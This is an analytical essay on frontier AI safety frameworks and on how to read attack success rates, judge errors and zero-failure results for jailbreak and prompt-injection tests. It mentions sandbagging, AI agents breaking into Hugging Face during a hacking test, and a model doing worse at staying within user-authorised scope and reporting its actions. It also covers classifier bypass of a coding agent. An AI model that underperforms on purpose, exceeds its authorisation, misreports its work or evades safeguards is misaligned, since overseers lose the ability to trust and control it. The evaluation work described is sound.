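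OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the Capabilities Report is the old scorecard under a new name. Test scores still start the process, but the company's Safety Advisory Group bases its decision on all the available evidence, including how sound the tests were. It can treat a model as High even if the model scored below the threshold.

This flexibility matters when a model does worse on a test than it would in real use, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI plans to find a testing method that overcomes the problem or, failing that, to use a cautious estimate of the most the model could do. Suppose the threshold is 50% and a model answers 40% of the questions about weapons correctly. If the testers suspect that it could manage 60%, they should use 60%. A rule that used only the measured score would pass the model because it had underperformed. But the testers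 have to choose the estimate, and two careful testers might choose different figures.

OpenAI also narrowed the list of risks. A risk now gets its own thresholds only if it is plausible, severe, new, measurable, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement qualified, but persuasion did not. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI now deals with persuasion through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. It moved five dangers, including sandbagging and nuclear weapons, to a list for further research.

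It makes sense to require that a risk be measurable, since a threshold would mean little without a test. But whether a danger gets a threshold then depends partly on how well it can be tested, and some of the worst dangers may be the hardest to test. The row for unknown unknowns also disappeared. It was never much of a measurement, but it was a reminder to readers of the scorecard that the list might be incomplete.

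*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the second version, calls the new structure more sensible than the first, but objects that the sections on safeguards barely address how sure OpenAI has to be that they work. It concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment". The framework says safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, so an advisory group could require 99% confidence or only 70% and claim to have followed it either way.

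### From safety levels to risk reports

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began with a firmer promise. It matched levels of capability with required protections, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and Anthropic would pause if a model was about to reach the next level before the protections were ready. Williams and Freund point out that, from the second version on, the policy let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor was about to reach the same level without equivalent ones. Many readers still took the promise as binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them.

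Definite rules did make it possible to tell when Anthropic had broken them. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses from the first year. It completed one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. Some tests didn't use basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step. In one area, Anthropic hadn't designed the tests to establish the safety margin the policy required. It judged that none of these lapses had made its models appreciably less safe, and extended the interval between tests to six months.

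The missed deadline was the easiest lapse to detect and probably the least important. Weak testing techniques could have made a dangerous model look harmless, and nobody could have discovered that from the dates.

By February 2026 one of Anthropic's thresholds had become hard to apply. A model would cross it if it could do the whole job of a junior researcher who works for the company remotely. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although the model hadn't crossed the threshold at which a similar document is required.

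Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. It kept its existing protections, known as ASL-3, but dropped the implied promise to pause. Some of the stronger protections it had planned became recommendations for the whole industry. In exchange, Anthropic committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risks. Each report has to assess the overall risk and give the company's reasons for carrying on. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of non-binding safety goals.

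Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if it stopped while less careful companies carried on, they would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. OpenAI's framework has a milder clause about competition. If a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but it must announce this and stay more protective than the rival.

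Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly protections or even a pause. Campbell's law applies here to the people who run the tests. A company that can report a high risk without having to stop should find it easier to be candid. But it could also report an unacceptable risk and release the model anyway, and Williams and Freund doubt that such a report would alarm the public as much as a pause would.

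Anthropic had revised the new policy three times by the end of May. The first revision, in April, clarified a threshold for models that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Despite its numbers, this wording could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. A model could meet the second definition but not the first if researchers worked twice as fast but had to wait for computing power. Anthropic said it had meant the first. The third revision, the latest in the company's log, changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to better match the danger the company had in mind.

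The companies also disagree about which risks need a threshold. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It added one for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework. Google DeepMind also reviews a written safety case before it releases a model that has reached one of these levels. Anthropic's version 3.0 added a category for sabotage by AI models but removed radiological and nuclear risks and its references to cyber operations. Six months later, OpenAI had a model whose cyber skills it considered Critical.

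### Release decisions in 2026

OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any of its models reached a Critical rating. In May 2026, it still described the existing framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that rating for the cyber skills of an upcoming model, Astra.

OpenAI was already dealing with a related problem. While taking a hacking test, some of its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Astra wasn't involved, but OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and held back its largest planned run for longer. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also expanded its monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

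OpenAI did not rely on a single score to rate Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen some of the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In expert-led trials, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary account.

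A model can be rated Critical if it finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in "many" well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI's examples came from a browser and an operating system, and someone wanting to avoid the rating could have argued that two systems aren't many. OpenAI considered the evidence as a whole and chose the higher rating, so in this case discretion led to more caution.

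OpenAI released Astra despite the Critical rating. It restricted access to the model's most advanced cyber functions, added monitoring that can stop suspicious activity, and trained the model to refuse more requests. In OpenAI's own tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on other layers of defence to deal with the remaining requests, about one in 12, and concluded that the layers together were good enough for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* describes Astra as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed.

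Judging the layers together is reasonable, because a model that refuses less can be safer if the monitoring behind it is better. But OpenAI's framework also calls for a minimum standard for each safeguard, and the announcement doesn't give one for refusals. Outsiders know that OpenAI accepted 91.5%, but not what figure would have stopped the release.

Later in September, OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, named two tests on which it had done worse than its predecessor, one of whether it stayed within the scope that users had authorised and one of whether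 it reported what it had done (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, 2026).

Neither of these has a High or Critical threshold in the 2025 framework. An index that averaged all of the model's results could also have hidden both declines behind improvements elsewhere. OpenAI had to decide how large a decline it would accept, and it gave up a planned launch as a result. This is good evidence that a company can use its discretion to decide against a launch, but outsiders can't tell from it how often OpenAI has seen similar declines and released the model anyway.

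A sudden jump in ability would be harder to handle than a measured decline. If models improve gradually towards Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, testers can watch them approach it and prepare. If the ability to design such a weapon appears all at once, the last model before the jump may look much like earlier ones. Neither a fixed limit nor a well-written report would solve that problem, because both depend on the same tests.

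### Who checks the judgement

The main objection to written judgement is that outsiders can't easily tell when a company has judged wrongly or slanted its judgement. If the insurer has a 5% limit and releases an agent that scored 7%, anybody who knows both numbers can see that it broke its own rule. But people writing a long report can nearly always find reasons to go ahead, particularly when their employer has already spent a fortune on the model.

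Williams and Freund describe Anthropic as "grading its own homework" because it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports. Version 3.0 required independent review of a Risk Report only if the report covered an extremely capable model and Anthropic had removed a significant amount from the public version. Anthropic replied that no well-established organisations existed to do more. In late April, some weeks after Williams and Freund wrote, Anthropic empowered its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its directors, to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. This answers part of the objection, provided the trust uses the power.

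Claims by rival companies are just as hard to compare. After OpenAI announced its pause in training, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might make a pause necessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That may be true, but a reader would need evidence from inside both companies to know.

Defenders of judgement reply that a precise threshold on a poor measure gives false assurance. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench meant less than it seemed to, because Astra might have seen the material before. Tests can also miss a problem entirely. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff access to a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the existing tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. A company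 that had promised only to pass the old tests could have continued access without breaking its promise.

Thresholds don't remove self-assessment either. The company usually picks the test, runs it and decides how hard to try to draw out the model's capabilities, and Anthropic's lapses in its first year show how that can go wrong without any bad intent. Many thresholds also look like fixed limits but take judgement to apply, such as those that refer to "many" critical systems or a junior researcher's whole job.

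For example, OpenAI's April 2025 framework says the company should halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August, after setting new safety and security requirements, and announced the Critical rating four days later. The announcement still linked to the April 2025 framework because OpenAI had not yet published its promised revision, which it was still working on at the end of September. OpenAI evidently thought the new requirements were enough to count as the missing standard, but a critic could read the rule differently.

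Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's new policy at first but later changed their minds. They think the company had three options. It could have kept its promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise but used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate the risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and publish more, which they consider the best option. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the additional reports.

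Their argument is convincing when a company wouldn't keep its promise. It is a weaker case against thresholds in general, because it depends on the company being free to abandon them when competition gets tough. Williams and Freund themselves argue that Anthropic should push harder for regulation if competition is the real obstacle.

A written judgement is also easier to check if the company states beforehand what would change its mind. OpenAI already does something like this when it sets the scores that suggest a model has reached a threshold. It could do the same in public for safeguards and alignment, for instance by announcing, before testing, how large a decline in honesty would stop a release. It could still depart from that limit, but it would have to explain why, and readers could compare the explanation with its earlier statement.

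On 28 September, the day the news about GPT-6.1 Astra broke, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any large training run of this kind continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI admits that it will be hard to make such arguments as rigorous for AI. An aviation regulator who finds the argument unpersuasive can also keep the aircraft on the ground, while OpenAI's advisory group can only make a recommendation to the company's leaders.

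## When two attack success rates can be compared

When OpenAI compared GPT-6.1 Astra with its predecessor, it knew how it had tested each model, but a buyer comparing figures from two vendors usually knows much less about the tests. Suppose the insurer asks two vendors how often attacks succeed against their claims agents. The first reports 4%, having sent each attack once. The second reports 10%, having sent each attack ten times and counted it as a success if it worked at least once. If each try against the second agent has an independent 1% chance of working, about 10% of attacks will work within ten tries. In that case, a single try is a quarter as likely to fool the second agent as the first, even though the second has the worse reported score.

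### What the rate is an estimate of

Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft argue that mismatches like this are common in published research. They treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a probability, which depends on three choices. The success criteria define which responses count as harmful. The distribution of goals describes what attackers want and how often. The attack conditions cover everything else, such as the number of tries, what the attacker knows about the system and the settings it runs on. Changing any of these changes the probability being estimated, even if the system stays the same.

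On this account, a comparison is sound if the two estimands are comparable and each rate measures its own estimand accurately. In the imaginary medical trial, comparing two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the standard one would fail the first condition. Enrolling more patients wouldn't help, because the estimates would be more precise but would still cover different periods.

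A test's goals can also include harmless requests. Without any jailbreak, models complied with between 31% and 52% of the 160 supposedly harmful requests written for one earlier study. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Complying would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. A model that answered the harmless requests would have looked less safe than one that refused them.

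Comparing one system's rates for different harms has a similar problem. If 20% of attacks succeed on hate speech and 5% on fraud, the hate speech requests may have been easier to get past the safeguards. The comparison would make sense if both sets of requests came from real users.

Two tests can have the same estimand without being identical. To compare how often a system produces toxic speech in English and in French, a tester would need to use the same definition of toxic speech in both languages but different prompts in each.

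### One try or a hundred

If an attack has a chance p of working on each independent try, its chance of working at least once in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K

With p at 1%, that comes to about 63% for 100 tries. But an average of 1% can hide very different chances for different goals, and this matters a great deal once the attacker can try again:

| Chance of success per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
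|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every goal | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 2% for half the goals, none for the rest | 1% | 9% | 43% |
| 10% for a tenth of the goals, none for the rest | 1% | 7% | 10% |
| 100% for 4% of the goals, none for the rest | 4% | 4% | 4% |

If a tester tries each attack once, the system in the last row ranks as the worst of the four. By the fifth try, the system in the top row ranks worse than the one in the last row. Both rankings are valid, but they apply to attackers who are willing to try a different number of times.

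*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) predicts the attack success rate after many tries from how the chance of success per try varies across goals. It assumes that these chances follow a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of goals not achieved after N tries then falls roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where a smaller α means that more goals have a chance close to zero. If α is 0.5, an attacker needs four times as many tries to halve that share. The prediction depends on how well the curve fits the goals on which attacks almost never succeed, and their chances are the hardest to measure.

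Chouldechova and colleagues showed the effect of repetition by sending 100 harmful requests to the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, a family of Meta models from 2023. They collected 49 replies to each request under dozens of settings, including different temperatures, which control how much a model's replies vary. The success rate for single replies stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries climbed as the temperature rose. Many requests became less likely to succeed on any one try, while others went from practically no chance to a small one, which can add up to a large chance of at least one success over 49 tries.

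An earlier study of the same family of models reported success rates of 89% for its own attack method and 31% for a rival. It drew 392 replies per request for its own method and picked the most promising, but drew only one per request for the rival. A request with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time. The new method may still be better, but we can't tell from these two figures.

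Chouldechova and colleagues then tested repetition without any jailbreak. They sent the 160 requests from the study with the dating-app question to a smaller Llama 2 model, 50 times each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply was judged a success. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had reached 88% in the original study, with about as many tries. The two studies used different judges, so these rates aren't strictly comparable either, and some of the 83% must be harmless questions that got harmless answers. Still, anyone who claims that a jailbreak works should first show that it succeeds more often than repeating the request without it.

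Some testers count an attack as successful only if it works repeatedly. *The Great Pretender* (2026) found that this requirement can sharply lower the success rate for the same attack. An attack that works half the time will almost certainly work at least once in ten tries, but the chance that it works all ten times is about one in a thousand. A fraudster needs one payment to go through, so the insurer should count any success. Repeated success matters more when someone wants to sell a jailbreak to others, because it has to work reliably.

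*Fair ASR* (2026) found that the number of tries can reverse the ranking of attack methods. It recommends that testers publish a curve showing how success grows with each additional try, rather than choose a single number of tries. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) saw such a reversal on one model after changing both the number of replies and the way one method searched. A method that had led another by 32 percentage points then trailed it by 50. Because they made both changes, the number of tries may not explain the whole reversal.

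### When the judge makes mistakes

A judge can miss real successes and can raise false alarms. Its sensitivity is the share of successful attacks that it marks as successful, and its specificity is the share of failed attacks that it marks as failed. Together they determine what the tester sees, on average:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Take a judge with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and two agents with true rates of 10% and 2%:

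0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 12.5%

0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.5%

The first agent fails five times as often as the second but appears to fail less than twice as often. The second agent would also exceed the insurer's 5% limit, although its true failure rate is well below 5%. About three quarters of its apparent failures are false alarms, because nearly all the attacks failed and the judge wrongly counts one in 20 failed attacks as a success. False alarms are therefore a particular problem for the safest systems.

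If people label a sample of the replies, the tester can estimate the judge's error rates and work backwards. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) sets out the standard correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the second agent, this gives (0.065 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 2%. But the accuracy of the correction depends on the labelled sample. If 4% of attacks succeed, 100 randomly chosen replies will contain about four successes, too few to estimate sensitivity well. A poor judge also makes the denominator small, which magnifies any error in the numerator. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that if a judge that misses most failures reports none, the result puts no limit on the true rate without independent human labels.

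If the judge has the same error rates on both systems and is better than guessing, the system with the higher true attack success rate will still tend to have the higher observed one. The order can change when the judge's error rates differ between the systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed against two systems half the time and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. On the first system the judge mostly misses successful attacks, and on the second it mostly counts failed attacks as successes, so the observed success rates are 46% and 60%.

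Something similar happened when Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave eight automatic judges the same 1,040 replies from two older Llama models. Wan also labelled the replies by hand:

| Who judged the replies | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Wan, by hand | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench's judge | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% |

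The other six judges put the two models within a point of each other. HarmBench's judge missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama 3, most of which were requests for misinformation. OpenAI's tool scores only the reply and flags many refusals that mention bombs or weapons. After Wan and colleagues adjusted for the number of comparisons, chance could explain the gap HarmBench's judge found but probably not the one OpenAI's tool found. Wan alone labelled the replies by hand, so those labels are a reference point that may contain errors.

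All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies, but nearly all of those were obvious failures. The 112 disputed replies included 39 of the 48 that Wan had counted as successes. Testers who report only how often their judges agree can easily miss this disagreement over successes.

Correcting for the judge's errors can make a comparison worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models' answers to biology questions, using judges that were much better at marking one model than the other. Applying one model's correction to both favoured the wrong model with high confidence. The questions didn't involve attacks, but the same arithmetic applies to attack success rates, so a tester comparing two agents needs labelled replies from each.

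Attack success rates also depend on how a study counts replies that the judge refuses to rate. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), which tested several defences, the language model used as a judge refused to rate 240 of 8,003 replies. A second model rated those replies and counted 167 as successful attacks. Treating the refusals as failed attacks would have understated the success rate by 7 to 9 points for most of the defences. It would not have changed the rate for the strongest defence, which let so little through that the judge refused none of its replies. The weaker defences would therefore have looked better than they were, and closer to the strongest one.

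Scanners face the same problem on a larger scale. After Erez and colleagues found that Garak's judges often disagreed with a language model, they used another model to check both. Garak's judges matched the checker's verdicts 72% of the time, and the language model matched them 89% of the time. The checker agreed with a person on 93% of 200 replies. However, Garak's simpler rules did better than the language model in four of the 22 disputed categories, so replacing a judge with a language model isn't always an improvement.

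Erez and colleagues estimate that the choice of judge could move a reported rate by up to 33 points in either direction. The shift would be that large only if all the judge's mistakes pushed the rate the same way. In practice, missed successes and false alarms partly cancel out.

### Mistakes and different definitions

Judges can also disagree because they use different criteria. Some count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, while others count only replies that could plausibly cause harm. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Many of the rest took a definition from earlier work or left it to the judge.

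Different definitions of success can give very different rates for the same attacks. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, one group of attacks succeeded 96% of the time according to a judge that looked for refusal phrases, and 2.7% of the time according to a language model that checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. The group ranked first of eight under the first judge and last under the second. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the replies and found that 31 merely restated the request, so they contained no refusal but would have been no use to an attacker.

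Extra tries make this worse, because each one is another chance for a failed attack to be counted as a success. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered requests to a Llama 2 model 100 times each. Every request got at least one reply without a refusal phrase, but the stricter judge counted only half of the requests as successes. Measuring a success rate over 100 tries therefore requires a more accurate judge than measuring it over one try.

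### One message or a conversation

Most safety benchmarks send one message and judge the reply. In May 2026 two researchers at the networking company Cisco compared this with tests in which the attacker could respond to what the model wrote. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 commercial models, since overtaken by newer ones, with 2,006 single messages each and nearly 7,000 attacks in conversations overall. Six of them show how much the order changed:

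| Model | Success with one message | Success in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |

In conversations, attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 about three times as often as against Nova 2 Lite, yet a buyer who looked only at single-message results would choose GPT-5.4. The two Grok rows are for the same model with one setting changed, so a buyer also needs to know which settings the tester used.

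Cisco sells security products, so it benefits if buyers conclude that models need more protection than their makers provide. That is a reason to examine the method carefully, but it doesn't explain why Nova 2 Lite did so much better in conversation. Conley and Chang acknowledge that they chose the attacks partly because they tended to work, tested models without the filters a finished product might have, and relied on existing verdicts without rechecking them.

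Subtracting one of a model's two rates from the other is also the kind of comparison Chouldechova and colleagues warn about, because one is a share of messages and the other is a share of attacks within conversations. GPT-5.4's rise from 2.74% to 24.68% therefore doesn't measure how much conversation weakens its safeguards. The change in the models' ranking between columns is better evidence, because each column compares models on the same kind of test.

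Small differences within a column still mean little. Six of the 15 models had conversation rates between 11% and 14%. With an average of about 466 attacks per model, each of those rates has a margin of error of roughly three points. The true margin is probably larger, because the attacks came from only about 97 conversations per model and attacks in the same conversation are likely to have similar results.

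### What a ranking under standard conditions is worth

Defenders of rankings reasonably argue that if every model faces the same attacks, number of tries and judge, the order should still be useful even if the absolute rates are wrong. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) relies on this argument. For most of its attack methods, it used the same 7,826 harmful goals on every model tested with that method. It counted a success only when at least four of five judges agreed, and it argues that any remaining bias would move all the rates in the same direction.

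That is plausible when the models write in similar ways, but testers need to check that assumption. OpenAI's moderation tool made far more mistakes on one of the two Llama models than on the other. Adding judges wouldn't necessarily help. In the study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, the panel saw only the attempts that an earlier automatic scorer had flagged, so it couldn't recover any successes the scorer had missed. If the scorer missed more successes for one model, the comparison would favour that model.

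The same attacks may be harder on one system than on another. NIST's staff and their British colleagues tailored new attacks to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Using those attacks to compare it with a rival would be unfair, because nobody had spent the same effort on the rival. A tester can run the same attacks on every system or have skilled attackers spend the same amount of effort on each, and the two approaches may produce different rankings.

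Standardisation works well for large differences. All eight judges that Wan and colleagues tested put one attack method far ahead of another, although the gap ranged from 58 to 91 points. In Cisco's conversation tests, the attack success rate was 8% for Nova 2 Lite and 88% for Grok without reasoning. A judge would have to be extremely inconsistent to create that whole gap.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, accepts the criticisms of attack success rates but rejects the conclusion that safety tests are nearly worthless. She argues that testers should state exactly which claim a result supports and calculate how strongly it supports it. A test is more useful the better it separates safe systems from unsafe ones. If an attack works 90% of the time against both, a tester learns nothing from it. An attack that works 90% of the time against unsafe systems and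 10% against safe ones is far more useful.

A lower attack success rate under standard conditions can show that one system resisted a particular test better than another, if the gap exceeds the margin of error and the judge treats both systems about equally. A buyer who expects similar attacks then has good reason to prefer that system. But the ranking doesn't show how much safer it is, since a fivefold difference can look like a twofold one. It also doesn't show whether the order would hold against a more patient attacker, or whether the best system is good enough to handle payments.

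The insurer could get a more useful comparison by testing both vendors' agents itself. It would send each agent the same malicious invoices, let the attacker try as often as a fraudster plausibly would, and count only completed payments to the wrong account. The bank's records would show which payments went through, so the insurer wouldn't need a language model to judge whether these attacks succeeded.

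## What a score of zero does and does not show

Suppose the insurer runs this test on one vendor's agent and no payment goes to the wrong account. That result alone does not show that the agent resists malicious invoices. An agent with a small weakness can easily pass a short test, and so can a very vulnerable agent if the attacks are poor. Anthropic published a prominent score of zero in August 2026, when it changed how its coding agent, Claude Code, gets permission to act.

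### No successes in 720 attempts

Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. In auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks these actions so that the developer doesn't have to. Separate filters, called probes, check web pages, files and other incoming material for hidden instructions. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to requiring the developer's approval. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers on 14 August.

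Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test how well coding agents resist prompt injection. Trajectory Labs used 72 scenarios that it had kept from Anthropic, and ran each one ten times. Outside a test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as stolen data or a fraudulent payment. Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 each faced 720 attempts in auto mode, and none succeeded. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex with automatic review switched on, 5.83% of attempts succeeded.

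Anthropic published the result with several limits of the test's design. The attacks were optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that wasn't in the comparison. This made them equally new to every model tested, but it also meant that nobody revised them after seeing how auto mode responded. Both agents used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs built, so the test left out any safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. OpenAI had also updated its automatic review since the test, which could change its score.

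The zero is weak evidence about auto mode itself. With the safeguards off, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts. At that rate, a classifier that did nothing would have had about a one-in-seven chance of a perfect score across all three models.

The system card for Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, gives better evidence for auto mode. Anthropic tested its models in 129 browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Without safeguards, attackers succeeded in 81 scenarios against the older Opus 4.8 and 71 against Mythos 5. With auto mode on, they succeeded in one against Opus 4.8 and none against Mythos 5. Since these attacks worked on the unprotected models, auto mode must have stopped nearly all of them.

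For Opus 5, the system card gives these results with the model's extended reasoning switched on:

| Test | Size | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 3.70% of attempts, 11 scenarios | None, with auto mode |
| Coding | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 0.56% of attempts, 13 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 4 scenarios, with probes only |
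| Controlling a computer through its screen | 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 0.54% of attempts, 1 scenario | 0.25% of attempts, 1 scenario, with probes only |

The coding test most closely resembles Claude Code's usual work, and the attacker still broke one scenario in ten with the probes on. The classifier might have stopped those attacks too, but this test didn't include it. On a separate benchmark from Gray Swan and several partners, an attacker had a 2.0% chance of succeeding against Opus 5 within 15 attempts, compared with 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5 was very resistant by the standards of mid-2026, but its score was zero in only some of the tests.

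### The rule of three

If each independent attempt has a chance p of succeeding, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. A tester who has seen no successes can ask how large p could be before such a clean result became surprising. If "surprising" means a chance of less than 5%, the limit is where

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand popularised this shortcut, the rule of three, in a 1983 medical article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* A surgeon who has lost no patients in 30 operations could still have a true death rate of nearly 10%.

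For 720 independent attempts, the rule gives an upper bound of 3/720, or about 0.4%. But Trajectory Labs ran only 72 different scenarios. If an attack either always works in a given scenario or never does, the nine repeats of each scenario add no information, and the bound rises tenfold to 3/72, or about 4%.

The 720 failures can't show which bound is closer to the truth, because a tester needs some successes to see whether they cluster in a few scenarios. In Anthropic's browser test, 3.70% of 1,290 attempts against Opus 5 without safeguards succeeded, or about 48. Those successes fell in 11 scenarios, when about 40 would be expected if every attempt had the same independent chance of success. Success evidently depended heavily on the scenario. The same may be true of the Trajectory Labs test, so 4% is the safer bound there. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) gives the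 same warning about its own experiments with a coding agent, describing its counts as "runs, not independent samples".

Even 72 may overstate the number of independent trials if the scenarios share a few underlying techniques. Suppose they all relied on eight techniques, and each one either beats auto mode or doesn't. The test would then amount to eight independent trials, and a score of zero would be unsurprising even if up to 31% of such techniques worked.

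Each bound is the highest success rate that the test was too small to rule out, not an estimate of the true rate. The true rate for attacks like these may be 0.1% or lower, so a bound of 4% doesn't mean a buyer should expect 4% of them to succeed.

The insurer's 60 scenarios were therefore barely enough for its own release threshold of 5%. The upper bound would have been 4.9% if no scenario had produced a success, and nearly 8% if one had. To show that fewer than one attack in 1,000 succeeds, the team would need about 3,000 independent scenarios with no successes, and writing those would take far longer than rerunning the 60 it has.

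### Attacks outside the sample

Both bounds apply only to attacks like the ones Trajectory Labs tried. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that a targeted attack from outside that set succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode in 60 to 80% of attempts. The security researcher Johann Rehberger ran three variants of the attack five times each in late August.

Five runs are far too few to measure an attack's success rate, since four successes would be unsurprising at any true rate from about 28% to 99%. But even a few successes show that an attack can work, while 720 failures can't rule out the existence of a successful attack.

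Anthropic told Rehberger that auto mode was working as designed. In his paraphrase, the company called it a convenience feature "backed by a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) first treated the attack as a failure to stop prompt injection, but three days later he agreed with a reader that it wasn't a classic prompt injection. The zero in the Trajectory Labs test is therefore still correct, since that test covered only prompt injection. But an attacker's program running on a developer's computer can do the same harm whichever class the attack belongs to.

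A little algebra shows how much an untested class can matter. Let q be the share of real attacks that belong to classes the test left out. Then

overall rate = (1 − q) × tested rate + q × untested rate

Since nobody has tried the untested attacks, a cautious tester has to allow for all of them working. If q is 10% and the tested rate could be as high as 4%, the overall rate could reach

0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 100% = 13.6%

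or about 14%. More tests of the same kind would hardly help. A million clean runs would bring the tested rate close to zero, but the total could still be 10%. A few attempts at the missing class would do much more to narrow the range.

The 10% is also a guess about what attackers will do, and attackers can change their methods. The next table shows the overall rate as more of them turn to the untested class. The last column gives that rate if tested attacks never work and untested ones work 70% of the time.

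| Share of attacks from the untested class | Upper bound if nothing is known about that class | Overall rate if untested attacks work 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4% | 0% |
| 10% | 14% | 7% |
| 50% | 52% | 35% |
| 100% | 100% | 70% |

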